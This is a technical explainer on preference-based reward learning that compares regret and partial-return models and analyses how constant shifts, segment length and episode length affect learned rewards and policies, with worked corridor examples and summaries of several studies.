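The labels don't determine the advantage exactly, because adding a constant to every value leaves the predictions for equally long segments unchanged. In the corridor, values of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 fit as well as 0, −1 and −2. From distance 5, an agent trained with the shifted values as rewards gets 7.5 for walking to the goal and 500 for standing still for a thousand steps, so it never finishes. The same happens with any shift above 1. But an agent that picks the action with the highest value at each step still walks to the goal, because the shift doesn't change which action that is.

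A negative shift can lead a policy to end a task that should continue. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step it stands, and dropping to the floor earns nothing and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, standing forever is worth 100, so the advantage is 0 for standing and −100 for dropping. If the fitted advantages are 0.5 too low, standing forever totals −50 and dropping totals −100.5, so the robot still stands. But if the engineer trains it on the same fitted advantages with $\gamma = 0.999$, standing forever totals −500 and the robot drops. The discount factor therefore matters again once the fitted advantages contain an error.

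The fitted value for dropping may also be much too high. Raters would prefer standing almost every time whether the difference was 10 or 100, so the labels would be nearly the same in both cases. If the fitted value for dropping is −10, the same shift of −0.5 makes the robot drop even with $\gamma = 0.99$.

The loop rule also applies when the learned function is used as a reward. Without discounting, an agent trained on it never ends the episode if some loop has a positive total, and always ends it if every loop has a negative total. In a task that should end, the exact advantage gives each loop the same total as the true reward, because the shaping terms cancel around the loop, so only an error in the learned values can change the sign. If actions have uncertain results, the agent's choice depends on the sign of the highest average reward per step that any policy can sustain, instead of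 the total of the best loop.

Knox and colleagues used the rule to predict when training on the learned advantage would do better or worse than picking the action with the highest value. A loop with a positive total puts the trained agent at a disadvantage in tasks that should end but can help it in tasks that should continue. If all loops have negative totals, the reverse holds.

The test of these predictions used 90 grid worlds of at most ten squares each. In 60 of them the agent should eventually end the episode, and in the other 30 it should continue forever. The learner saw 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons of one-step or two-step segments, with or without noise in the labels, for a total of 1,080 runs. The two methods performed equally well in 1,005 runs. Of the other 75, 73 matched the prediction, and in the remaining two both methods were near-optimal.

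Knox and colleagues formed their hypothesis by analysing the same 90 worlds, so this was not an independent test. But the rule follows from arithmetic, and the runs show that almost nothing else caused the two methods to differ. An engineer still can't tell in advance which way a learned function will push the agent, because the researchers don't know what makes the best loop's total positive or negative.

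### Pulling the best value back to zero

One correction is to subtract the highest learned value in each state from all the values in that state. In the corridor, this turns 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 back into 0, −1 and −2. Knox and colleagues found no difference between the two methods in the 90 grid worlds when they applied this correction.

They nevertheless advise against it, because it is justified only if raters judge by regret. If raters judge by summed reward, every action in the corridor would have a learned value of −1. Subtracting the highest value would make them all zero, and the agent would have no reason to walk to the goal. An engineer who is sure that raters judge by regret doesn't need the correction, since picking the action with the highest value is simpler.

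An engineer can pad segments with an absorbing state without deciding whether raters judge by summed reward or by regret. Suppose raters compare the earlier agent, which reaches the goal in one step and spends the second in the absorbing state, with one that takes two steps toward the goal in the middle of the corridor. If they judge by summed reward, the learned value of a step toward the goal is −1, as before, which is the correct reward. If they judge by regret, they have no preference, because neither agent has made a mistake. The two segments then tie only if the learned value is 0, which is the correct advantage.

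In practice, padding helps a great deal but doesn't fully correct the problem. Knox and colleagues used comparisons of three-step segments from 30 random grid worlds, with labels based on regret. Agents trained with the learned function as a reward did poorly without padding and significantly better with it, except at the smallest number of comparisons, 300. Padding made no noticeable difference to agents that picked the action with the highest learned value. It moved the highest learned value in each state closer to zero, and the shift grew with the number of comparisons, but the values did not reach zero.

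The effect of the remaining error depends on the task. In the corridor, an error of 0.05 is harmless because standing still loses a full point. In a task that should continue, the exact advantages around the best loop add up to zero, so without discounting, even a tiny negative error makes ending the episode better than continuing. Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias toward or against ending often remains even with padding, so they don't consider the partial-return model safe to rely on.

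### Acting on the learned advantage directly

Picking the action with the highest learned value avoids the zero-point problem and requires no reinforcement learning. In Knox and colleagues' Q-learning experiment, this method outperformed every version that included a reinforcement learning step.

But it depends more heavily on how raters judge. If they judge by summed reward, all actions in the corridor have a learned value of −1, so the agent has no basis for choosing among them. An agent trained with −1 per step as its reward would still find the goal. Using the learned function as a reward can therefore work whichever way raters judge, as long as its zero point is about right. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the partial-return model has worked so well in practice even though it is a poor description of how people judge.

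Finding the highest value can itself be difficult. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so the software can't check them all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid this search by learning the policy itself from the comparisons. Their method, CPL, builds on *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The weight of the bonus is $\alpha$. In this setting, an action's advantage depends only on the probability that the best policy gives it:

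$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

CPL replaces the advantage in the regret preference model with the right-hand side. It then adjusts the policy until its action probabilities predict the raters' choices.

Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and the current policy in the corridor steps toward the goal 70% of the time, stands still 20% of the time and steps away 10% of the time. If a rater compares two steps toward the goal with two steps away, the model's probability for the first segment is

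$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.98.$$

A constant shift is impossible here because adding 1 to the logarithm of every probability would multiply each probability by about 2.7, and the probabilities would no longer sum to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy given unlimited labels from raters who follow the regret model.

A similar ambiguity remains when data is limited, because a policy can shift probability to actions that appear in no recording and still fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose the comparisons include only two of three possible actions, and raters prefer each equally often. A policy that gives the three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these comparisons as well as one that gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, although the second mostly takes an action that nobody has judged.

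Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss for a one-step comparison is 0.88 under the first policy and 1.43 under the second, so the fit favours actions that appear in the data.

### Mixed results with robot arms

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer. A computer labelled 64-step segments by their estimated regret. The main competitor, P-IQL, treated these labels as if they were based on summed reward, so it learned an approximate advantage and then trained a policy using that as the reward. With 10,000 comparisons, CPL did better in five of the six tasks. When the policies used camera images, also with 10,000 comparisons, the two methods did about equally well on most tasks, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5.

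The researchers also used 100 or 500 human choices per dataset for two simulated walking robots. CPL had a higher average score than P-IQL on three of the four datasets but a much lower one on the fourth (48 against 72). They suspect that the choices in that dataset didn't follow the regret model, because a single person had made them using rules planned in advance.

Later results for the robot arm were less favourable to CPL. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) roughly reproduced CPL's success rates on the original data in five of the six tasks, then generated new recordings. Across four new datasets and six tasks, P-IQL beat CPL in 23 of 24 comparisons. On one of the new datasets, CPL's success rate was 23% for picking an object from a bin, down from 76% on the original data, and 64% for pressing a button, up from 25%.

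The original code removed everything recorded after the arm succeeded, to keep successful steps from dominating the segments, but Cho and colleagues kept those steps in their dataset. This change may not be what hurt CPL, because they also used a simpler procedure to estimate regret, which may have made their labels noisier. Their new episodes all lasted 250 steps, so a constant shift in the reward could not lead P-IQL to prolong or shorten them. The comparison therefore leaves out tasks where episode length can vary, which are the ones where using an advantage as a reward is most dangerous.

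Cho and colleagues attribute CPL's weakness to its assumption that the agent acts optimally after each recorded action. They instead subtract the recorded agent's expected total from the best achievable total. The clumsy agent from the corridor needs about $2d$ steps from distance $d$, so when it steps from distance 3 to distance 2, its expected total, including that step, is $-1-4=-5$. The best total from distance 3 is −3, so this measure penalises the step by 2 points even though the step itself was optimal.

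The resulting method requires knowing or guessing which policy produced each recording. It beat CPL in 22 of the 24 comparisons on the new data, but the two did about equally well on the original data. The computer labelled the segments using the kind of regret that CPL assumes, so these results don't show that the new measure describes raters better.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL's loss to learn safe policies from existing recordings. CPL processes entire segments at once, so long ones require a lot of graphics memory. It also assumes that the engineer knows how strongly raters discount the future. Like CPL, SP3O learns a policy without a reward model. Assmus and colleagues found that both very short and very long segments could give SP3O worse results in a simulated running robot.

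### What a reward function would add

A policy or an advantage function describes good decisions in the environment the raters had in mind. If the environment changes, the best decisions may change even though people still want the same thing. Knox and colleagues mention this as a reason to learn a reward function, which may generalise better to new conditions and lets an agent improve by experiencing the long-term results of its actions.

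Suppose someone installs a lift in the corridor at distance 8 that takes the agent to the goal in one step. From distance 6, walking to the goal takes six steps, while going back to the lift and riding it takes three. An agent with the true reward of −1 per step can work out that the lift is better, because it gives a total of −3 instead of −6. The old advantages still assign 0 to each step toward the goal and −2 to each step away, so an agent that picks the action with the highest advantage keeps walking toward the goal.

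Training on the old advantages as rewards doesn't help either. Walking to the goal totals 0, while the two steps back to the lift already total −4. The agent would need new comparisons or a reward function recovered with the regret model to benefit from the lift.

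## How segment length changes what a comparison teaches

In some simulations longer segments led to better policies, in others shorter ones did, and in others an intermediate length worked best. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers held fixed while they changed the length. A rater who compares 20-step segments instead of single steps must either watch 20 times as much footage to answer the same number of questions, or answer a twentieth as many questions from the same amount of footage.

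### Routes longer than the segment

Comparisons of single steps can leave the best choice undetermined, no matter how many are collected. Suppose an agent can either fail at once, which loses 10 points and ends the episode, or take two steps to a safe ending. Raters compare single steps by reward and never make mistakes. The two-step route is better than failing if each step loses 4 points, for a total of 8, but worse if each loses 6, for a total of 12. Raters give the same labels in both cases, preferring either step of the route to failing and judging the two steps equal.

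The example of the van that could roll into a ditch used two-step segments, and Knox and colleagues show how to build such a task for any fixed segment length.

In general, let segments have $n$ steps, let failing cost $F$ points, and let the safe route take $n+1$ steps at a cost of $x$ each. A segment holds at most $n$ steps of the route, which together cost $nx$. As long as $nx$ is less than $F$, every segment without the failure beats every segment with it, and otherwise the segment with fewer costly steps wins. The labels are therefore identical for every $x$ between 0 and $F/n$. But the best choice changes at

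$$x = \frac{F}{n+1},$$

which lies inside that range.

With $F = 10$ and single steps, the labels can't distinguish costs below 5 from costs between 5 and 10. With 25-step segments and a 26-step route, the best choice changes at a cost of 0.385 and the labels change at 0.4, so the labels miss the change only for costs between those two values. If the route takes 100 steps, the best choice changes at 0.1, but 25-step segments still give the same labels up to 0.4. A segment long enough to hold the whole route removes the problem, because raters can then compare the route directly with the failure. An engineer can find a long enough segment for a particular task, but no single length works for every task.

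As with the van, only the raters' mistakes could reveal the difference. In the two-step example, the logistic formula predicts that raters prefer failing to a step of the route about once in 400 comparisons if the step loses 4 points, and once in 56 if it loses 6. Raters who judge by regret reveal the difference without making mistakes. At 4 points per step, failing has a regret of 2 and setting out on the route has none, so they prefer setting out. At 6 points per step, setting out has a regret of 2 and failing has none, so they prefer failing.

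### The same number of comparisons

Knox and colleagues tested segments of 1 to 20 steps on 30 random delivery maps. For each length, they generated segments by starting at random squares and taking random actions. They used each preference model to label between 3 and 3,000 pairs of segments and then to learn a reward from those labels. They measured success as the share of maps on which the learned reward led to near-optimal driving.

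The table gives the rank correlation between segment length and success, calculated separately at each of seven numbers of comparisons and then averaged. The correlation is 1 if success rises with every increase in length and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Preference model | Labels without noise | Labels with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Regret | 0.25 | 0.47 |

A rank correlation measures how consistently success rises with length, not by how much. The two figures for noisy labels are almost equal, yet the researchers saw a moderate improvement for the partial-return model and only a minor one for the regret model. The 0.25 was not statistically significant, but the other three correlations were, each with a p-value of 0.016. That is the lowest value the test can give with seven data points, and it means that all seven correlations were positive in each case.

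This design favored longer segments because they supplied more data. A set of 3,000 pairs contains 6,000 steps of driving if each segment is one step long, and 120,000 if each is 20 steps long. Knox and colleagues expected a trade-off, because a longer segment covers more events but makes it harder to work out which event the rater liked. Working this out was easy on their maps, because the fitting procedure only had to find the weights of a few known features. A neural network that learns from camera images would have more trouble dividing the credit among 20 steps.

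Padding probably explains part of the partial-return model's gain from longer segments. A one-step segment can't end early, so it can't reveal a constant shift. A 20-step segment can, because a van moving at random has many chances to hit a sheep or reach its destination before the last move. The regret model doesn't depend on early endings, which fits its smaller gain from length. The experiment varied length and early endings together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

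The choice between the two models mattered most for short segments. Without noise, the regret model did better at the shorter lengths, but at 20 steps the two did about equally well, with the partial-return model sometimes slightly ahead. With noise, the regret model generally did better, and the partial-return model's results varied more.

Segment length can also matter when an engineer assumes that people compare summed reward but they actually judge decisions, as may happen in real projects. Suppose two agents start at distance 10 in the corridor. One walks straight to the goal and the other stands still for two steps first. In any segment of up to 10 steps, both have the same summed reward, so the partial-return model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. At 11 steps, the direct agent has spent one step in the absorbing state, and its predicted chance rises to 73%. From 12 steps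 on it is 88%, which is what the regret model predicts for every length from two steps up. Longer segments therefore make the wrong assumption less harmful here, but only if they continue past the direct agent's arrival at the goal. Knox and colleagues' experiment on length didn't test this, because each model learned from labels that matched its assumptions.

### The same number of episodes

An engineer can also record a fixed number of episodes and decide how finely to cut each one. The rater watches the same footage however it is cut, but makes more comparisons if the segments are shorter.

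*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of how to choose segment length. It divides each episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal parts, and a rater judges every part. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to tasks with too many states to list, where each step's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features.

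Both papers study ratings of single segments, not comparisons between two. In one version, the rater gives a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the probability of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the segment's summed reward. In the other, the rater reports the sum with noise. The papers measure *learning loss*, the reward the learner forgoes while still learning. They call this "regret", but it is unrelated to the regret of a segment.

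With thumbs-up labels, the upper and lower bounds on learning loss both contain the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for a step. The table works this out for 24-step episodes and $r_{\max} = 1$. It also shows how rarely two agents would get a thumbs down, one earning 1 point per step and the other 0.75.

| Parts | Steps per part | Thumbs down at 1 per step | Thumbs down at 0.75 per step | Loss factor |
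|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1 in 26 billion | 1 in 66 million | 163,000 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 | 1 in 8,100 | 403 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 in 56 | 1 in 21 | 7.4 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 in 3.7 | 1 in 3.1 | 1.6 |

If the rater judges whole episodes, both agents get a thumbs up practically every time, so the learner can't tell from the labels which agent is better. Their sums of 24 and 18 lie far out on the logistic curve, where it is almost flat, a problem called *saturation*. If the rater judges four-step parts instead, the sums are 4 and 3, and a few hundred ratings are enough to tell the agents apart.

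A rough calculation shows where the factor comes from. Suppose one action is better than another by $\delta$ points per step. Choosing it throughout a part raises the part's sum by $\delta H/m$. The information in one rating grows with the square of this difference and with the slope of the logistic curve, so $K$ episodes with $m$ ratings each provide information of about

$$K m \cdot \text{slope} \cdot \left(\frac{\delta H}{m}\right)^2.$$

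The learner can't reliably find the better action until this reaches about 1. Until then it risks losing $\delta$ points in each of $KH$ steps. Solving for $\delta$ and multiplying by $KH$ gives a loss of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{K m}{\text{slope}}}.$$

When the sum $x$ is large, the slope of the curve is about $e^{-x}$. With $x = H r_{\max}/m$, the loss becomes $\sqrt{Km}$ times the exponential factor. Liu and colleagues' lower bound has this form, multiplied by $d$.

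The $\sqrt{m}$ reduces the benefit of cutting the episode into more parts, because the difference between two actions has fewer steps to add up over in a shorter part. In the example, the exponential factor times $\sqrt{m}$ is 18 for 6 parts, 9.4 for 12 and 8.1 for 24. Cutting the episode into single steps instead of pairs of steps doubles the number of answers and lowers the bound by only about 14%.

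The figure of 163,000 also matters less than it seems to, because the lower bound for whole episodes applies only after billions of episodes in this example. In any shorter run, the learner has learned almost nothing, and it can't lose more than the available reward.

With numerical scores, unlike comparisons, the information does not depend on $m$. Here the noise arises at every step, so the variance of a part's score is proportional to its length, $H/m$. This replaces the slope in the calculation above with $m/H$, and the information becomes $KH\delta^2$. Du and colleagues explain that the learner only needs a good estimate of the total for an episode. The scores add up to the same total with the same noise however the episode is cut. This would not hold for a rater whose errors are equally large for short and long parts, because cutting an episode into 24 parts would then add 24 errors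 to the total instead of one.

Simulations agree with the theory on both points. In a nine-state task with 100-step episodes, Du and colleagues found that the learning loss from thumbs-up labels rose very steeply as they reduced the number of parts from 20 to 1. The loss hardly changed with numerical scores, which they tested in an even smaller task. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with 24-step episodes, but this was a mild test of saturation. Rewards were at most 0.1 per step, so the exponential factor ranged only from 3.3 for whole episodes to 1.05 for single steps. Some of the improvement may also have come from their algorithm, whose rule for how much to explore depends on $m$.

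For a fixed number of parts, equal parts give the lowest bound on the loss for thumbs-up labels. Each part adds a term that grows exponentially with its length, so one long part can make up most of the sum. Cutting the 24 steps into four parts of 6 gives a sum of about 1,600, while parts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 give about 163,000. The bound grows with the square root of the sum, so it is about ten times larger for the uneven cut. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, equal parts also had the lowest loss, and the loss generally grew as the parts became more uneven.

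The bound doesn't settle whether cutting an episode according to its events, for example by giving each road junction its own clip, could work better than cutting it into equal parts. The bound assumes that every step could have the largest possible reward, but an uneven cut might be harmless if little happens in the long parts. Liu and colleagues say that the advantage of equal parts may come from the standard method of analysis, and they leave the question open.

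Comparisons saturate less easily than single ratings because a choice between two segments depends only on the difference between their total rewards, while a thumbs up depends on one segment's whole total. If two whole episodes earn 24 and 23 points, the partial-return model gives the better one a 73% chance of being preferred, although both would get a thumbs up almost every time. If they earn 24 and 18, that chance rises to 99.8%, and the labels give little information about whether the gap was 6 points or 10. Long segments are therefore a problem mainly when the two agents differ greatly in quality. An engineer can reduce the problem by pairing segments with similar predicted rewards.

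### The same amount of footage

The raters in this theory report only what happened in each segment. A rater who also guesses what will happen next has a harder job with a short segment, so long segments have an advantage that the theory leaves out. Assmus and colleagues include this advantage in their analysis of SP3O, their method without a reward model. In that analysis, the rater also estimates the reward that would follow a segment.

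Suppose a rater watches $N$ steps in total before each update of the policy, divided into segments of length $L$. Let $\nu$ be the largest error in the rater's estimate of the future. If one averages the segments' scores to estimate how good the policy is, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\,\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} \;+\; \gamma^{L-1}\nu.$$

The square-root term is the error from averaging over a limited number of segments, and it grows with $L$ because longer segments mean fewer of them. The other term comes from the rater's guess about the future. The guess starts at the last step of the segment, so discounting reduces its weight as the segment gets longer.

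With $\gamma = 0.9$, $N = 100{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\nu = 1$, the bound is as follows:

| Segment length | Error from averaging | Error from guessing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

Total error is lowest when segments are 29 steps long. If the rater watches four times as much footage, averaging becomes more accurate and the best length rises to 36 steps. More footage does not reduce the error from guessing, so single steps remain a poor choice however many the rater sees.

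The result depends heavily on how accurately raters predict future reward. Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so the total future reward is at most 10. Setting $\nu = 1$ therefore means a rater's prediction can be off by a tenth of that range. If the error were at most 0.1, the bound would be lowest for segments of a single step. The formula also treats the scores as known, so it leaves out the error in estimating them from raters' choices.

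To test the prediction, Assmus and colleagues trained a simulated running robot in episodes of 1,000 steps. They tried segment lengths from 5 to 40 steps and six budgets of footage, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged over 4,000 training runs with different random seeds. The best length increased with the budget, as the formula predicts.

The experiment gives less evidence about the reason. The simulated rater used the reward that the robot actually went on to collect, so it didn't have to guess the future. That reward varies by chance around the policy's expected reward, but it has none of the systematic error that a person's guess might have. The best length could also depend on other features of the algorithm, such as how hard it is to assign credit within a long segment.

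In another experiment, Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three methods that use whole runs. Two of them were P3O and Online DPO, a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training. The third, ZPG, compares runs of the current policy with runs of a slightly altered copy. The researchers varied the length of the episodes in three robot tasks and measured the final reward per step, averaged over 100 training runs:

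| Method | Four-legged robot | Running robot | Swimming robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP3O | improved | steady | improved |
| Online DPO | improved | got worse | got worse |
| P3O | steady | steady | got worse |
| ZPG | got worse | got worse | got worse |

At the longest episodes, SP3O beat the other methods in all three tasks with at least one of the segment lengths tried (5, 20 and 50 steps). Picking the best of the three lengths after seeing the results favours SP3O somewhat. Saturation is unlikely to explain why the other methods fell behind, because the researchers scaled the simulated rater's choices so that a given difference in reward per step was equally easy to detect at every episode length.

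SP3O, P3O and Online DPO used the same amount of footage, but SP3O needed far more answers. With 1,000-step episodes, Online DPO and P3O compared 45 pairs of runs per update, while SP3O with 20-step segments compared 2,250 pairs. At 50 answers per pair and 100 updates, SP3O needed about 11 million answers, against 225,000 for each of the other two. A person giving SP3O's answers at three seconds each would need more than 9,000 hours. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain.

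They also left out robot tasks in which episodes often end early, so their results don't show which segment length best prevents an agent from prolonging or cutting short an episode.

### How long a comparison takes

Counting footage in steps reflects a rater's time only if that time is proportional to clip length. Christiano and colleagues found that this holds only for longer clips. With very short clips, raters spent much of the time working out what was going on, so the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which rating time grew in proportion to length.

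Suppose a rater needs 2.5 seconds to take in the situation and then watches the two clips side by side. A pair of still frames takes 2.5 seconds, a pair of 1.5-second clips takes 4 and a pair of 10-second clips takes 12.5. In an hour, the rater can compare 1,440 pairs of frames, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips or 288 pairs of 10-second clips. Moving from frames to 1.5-second clips reduces the number of answers by a little over a third, but each answer then covers dozens of steps. Moving from 1.5-second to 10-second clips reduces the remaining number by about two thirds.

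This agrees with Christiano and colleagues' observation that the reward model learned much more from each comparison of longer clips than from each comparison of shorter ones, but much less from each frame. Their observation is consistent with both the studies that favour long segments and those that favour short ones, since one can measure either the number of answers needed or the amount of footage. They also trained simulated robots from computer-labelled comparisons of single frames, and performance was so much worse that they would have needed far more comparisons to match the results with clips. The computer needed no time to understand a frame, so the clips' advantage in that experiment came from the information in each label.

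Short clips can also produce uninformative ties. In many Atari games points are rare, so two clips often contain none. If the agent scores once every 100 steps, two randomly chosen 25-step clips both contain no score 56% of the time, and two single steps do so 98% of the time. Christiano and colleagues say that using clips kept such ties from making up a large majority of the computer's labels.

People need context as well. Christiano and colleagues found that longer Atari clips were often easier to compare. Their agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of cubes, with human labels, and they suspect the short clips were confusing.

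The time a rater needs to take in a scene also changes the best length in the SP3O formula. If this time equals the time needed to watch 20 steps, each segment takes as long as watching $L + 20$ steps, and $L + 20$ replaces $L$ under the square root. With the same numbers as before, the best length rises only from 29 to 32 steps for a rater whose guesses about the future can be off by 1. For a rater who predicts the future well, with guesses off by at most 0.1, it rises from a single step to about 7.

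## Comparing whole episodes

When a rater watches a complete episode, the task gives no more reward after the goal or the crash. The last state therefore has a value of zero, and the rewards in the recording add up to the full return. The partial-return model ignores where the agent ended up, which is its main weakness with short clips but doesn't matter for complete episodes. An episode with a higher summed reward can still contain worse decisions if the episodes start in different states or chance affects the results.

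All this holds only if the task itself ended the episode, or if a time limit is part of the task.

### Length becomes visible

Complete episodes often differ in length, and this changes what the labels can show. Let the two episodes have returns $R_1$ and $R_2$ and last $T_1$ and $T_2$ steps. If $P$ is the probability of preferring the first, the partial-return model sets its log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, equal to the difference in return. After a constant shift $c$, this becomes

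$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = R_1 - R_2 + c\,(T_1 - T_2).$$

Suppose two agents start at distance 3 in the corridor. One walks straight to the goal in 3 steps, while the other begins by moving one step away and needs 5.

| Reward per step | Return, 3 steps | Return, 5 steps | Log-odds for the shorter | Chance of picking the shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | −5 | 2 | 88% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
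| +1 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 12% |

If raters pick an episode that is two steps shorter 88% of the time, only a reward of −1 per step fits. Adding up only the recorded steps is equivalent to padding the shorter episode with two steps of zero reward.

Raters may care about length for reasons unrelated to the task. A long recording may bore them or look more thorough. Suppose each extra step adds as much to a recording's appeal as $b$ points of reward would. The log-odds for the shorter episode are then $2 - 2b$, and the fitted reward per step is $-1 + b$. With $b = 0.5$, raters pick the shorter episode 73% of the time, the fitted reward is −0.5 and the agent still walks to the goal. With $b = 1.5$, they pick it 27% of the time, the fitted reward is +0.5 and the agent never finishes.

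With $b = -1$, the agent loses an extra point at every step, which makes it impatient. The damage is subtler because the agent still goes to the goal, but it hurries over the rough floor, as in the earlier example of a rater who valued the time after the goal.

More labels of the same kind can't distinguish a rater's taste for longer or shorter episodes from a real reward for every step if that taste grows by the same amount with each step, because both affect the rater's choices in the same way. An engineer could try changing the playback speed. If raters mind the time they spend watching, their choices should change, whereas a real penalty for each step would stay the same.

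Discounting can again hide the effect of length when episodes are long. With $\gamma = 0.99$, adding $c$ to the reward at every step changes the log-odds between a 500-step and a 700-step episode by only $0.57c$, compared with $200c$ without discounting.

### What the totals leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited comparisons. They assumed finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and raters who judge by summed reward. The reward can depend on the whole transition, meaning the state, the action and the next state.

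| What raters compare | Mistakes | What the labels leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Complete episodes | At the logistic rates | Potential-based shaping with equal potentials at all start states, and the rewards of transitions that no episode can reach |
| Segments of any length | At the logistic rates | Only the rewards of transitions that can never happen |
| Complete episodes | None | At least everything in the first row, plus the scale of the reward |
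| Segments of any length | None | Impossible transitions and the scale in every task, and in some tasks any change that keeps single-step rewards in order and zero at zero |

With discounting, shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each transition. In the first row, the potential $\Phi$ is zero at terminal states and has the same value $k$ at every start state, so every return changes by $-k$ and comparisons between episodes cannot reveal the shaping. If raters only compare episodes that share a start state, $\Phi$ can also differ between start states without affecting any comparison, because both returns in a pair change by the same amount.

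Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step is not normally shaping of this kind. Over a path that returns to its starting state, undiscounted shaping adds zero in total, while the constant shift adds $c$ for every step. The labels can therefore rule out the shift when episodes vary in length. If all episodes have the same length, the shift is shaping, with a potential that depends on the number of steps left.

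In Skalse and colleagues' theorem, segments leave less of the reward undetermined than complete episodes do, because the theorem allows segments of different lengths, including a single step compared with an empty segment. The earlier sections, which found that segments can't settle even the sign of a step's reward, compared segments of equal length. An empty segment has a total reward of zero, so a rater in the corridor would choose the single step 27% of the time, which gives the step's reward directly. Nobody shows raters an empty clip, but comparing a two-step clip with its own first step serves the same purpose. The theorem doesn't cover the usual practice of comparing equally long clips, and the paper leaves limits on length to future work.

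### Moving reward between steps

Suppose every episode in the corridor starts at distance 3, and the fitted reward subtracts an extra 100 points for entering square 2 and adds them back for leaving it in either direction. Walking to the goal then gives −101, +99 and −1, for the same total of −3. The five-step episode gives −1, −1, −101, +99 and −1, for the same total of −5. Pacing between squares 3 and 2 gains nothing, since each round trip still loses 2 points.

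Individual steps now have absurd rewards, but an agent that maximises the undiscounted total behaves correctly. Even if the environment's dynamics change, the shaped reward has the same best policy as the original, so the agent could still make good use of a new lift if it had the right reward for riding it. But if no episode could have included such a ride, that reward is arbitrary.

The displaced reward does harm if the agent discounts later rewards more than the raters did. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the true reward, walking to the goal from distance 3 is worth −2.7 and standing still forever is worth −10. With the displaced reward, walking is worth −12.7 because the agent discounts the reward that makes up for the early penalty, so the agent stands still. Even with the right discount factor, a learning algorithm has to learn that a step with reward −101 leads to one with reward +99, which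 may take many attempts.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that most kinds of data they study are enough to find the best policy in a fixed environment. Comparisons made without mistakes are an exception when chance affects the results, as in the lottery.

### One label for hundreds of steps

Comparing two complete episodes gives the fitting procedure only one label for adjusting many rewards. In their reward-repair study, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used episodes of 100 steps in a gridworld, 192 in a pandemic simulation and 300 in a traffic simulation. Each label in the traffic task therefore covers two episodes, or 600 steps, and perhaps only a few of those steps explain the choice. The researchers suspect that this made their results noisier.

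They accepted this drawback because they were simulating raters. They would have liked to label segments by regret, which describes people's choices better than partial return does, but computing regret takes a very large amount of computation in tasks like theirs. Labelling segments by summed reward would have been easy, but they expected the resulting choices to differ from people's. Comparing complete runs with the same start and end let them use summed reward while still following a preference model that accounts for where the agent ends up.

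This is a good reason for simulated labels, but it doesn't show that people judge complete runs by their totals. The authors say it is unclear whether people would use regret in that setting, even though one of their theorems assumes they would.

In a fourth task, controlling a diabetes patient's insulin, the episodes had 5,760 steps and were too long to fit in memory. The researchers cut them into thirds, so a comparison can again omit what happens later in the episode. Their simulated rater also used $\gamma = 0.99$, so the first 459 steps of each 1,920-step part carry 99% of the weight. A mistake near the end of a part would hardly affect the label.

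A human rater would struggle with such recordings for other reasons. At the speed of Christiano and colleagues' robot clips, a 1,000-step episode would last 25 to 100 seconds, while their raters typically spent three to five seconds on a comparison. The rater would also have to remember the early events and weigh them against the ending.

Luck also affects which episode earns the higher total. Suppose chance adds or subtracts a point at every move, and one driver earns 0.1 points more per move on average. Over 100 moves, the better driver finishes with the higher total only about three times in four. A rater who adds up rewards perfectly will prefer the worse driver in the remaining cases. Any single label is therefore weak evidence of skill, but with enough labels the fit can assign the credit to the lucky events, since the recording shows them.

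### Would feedback on every step be better?

*Outcome supervision* gives a learner one score for a complete episode, while *process supervision* gives a score for every step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that, when learning from existing recordings, outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision as episodes get longer. Many researchers had expected the extra data needed to grow exponentially.

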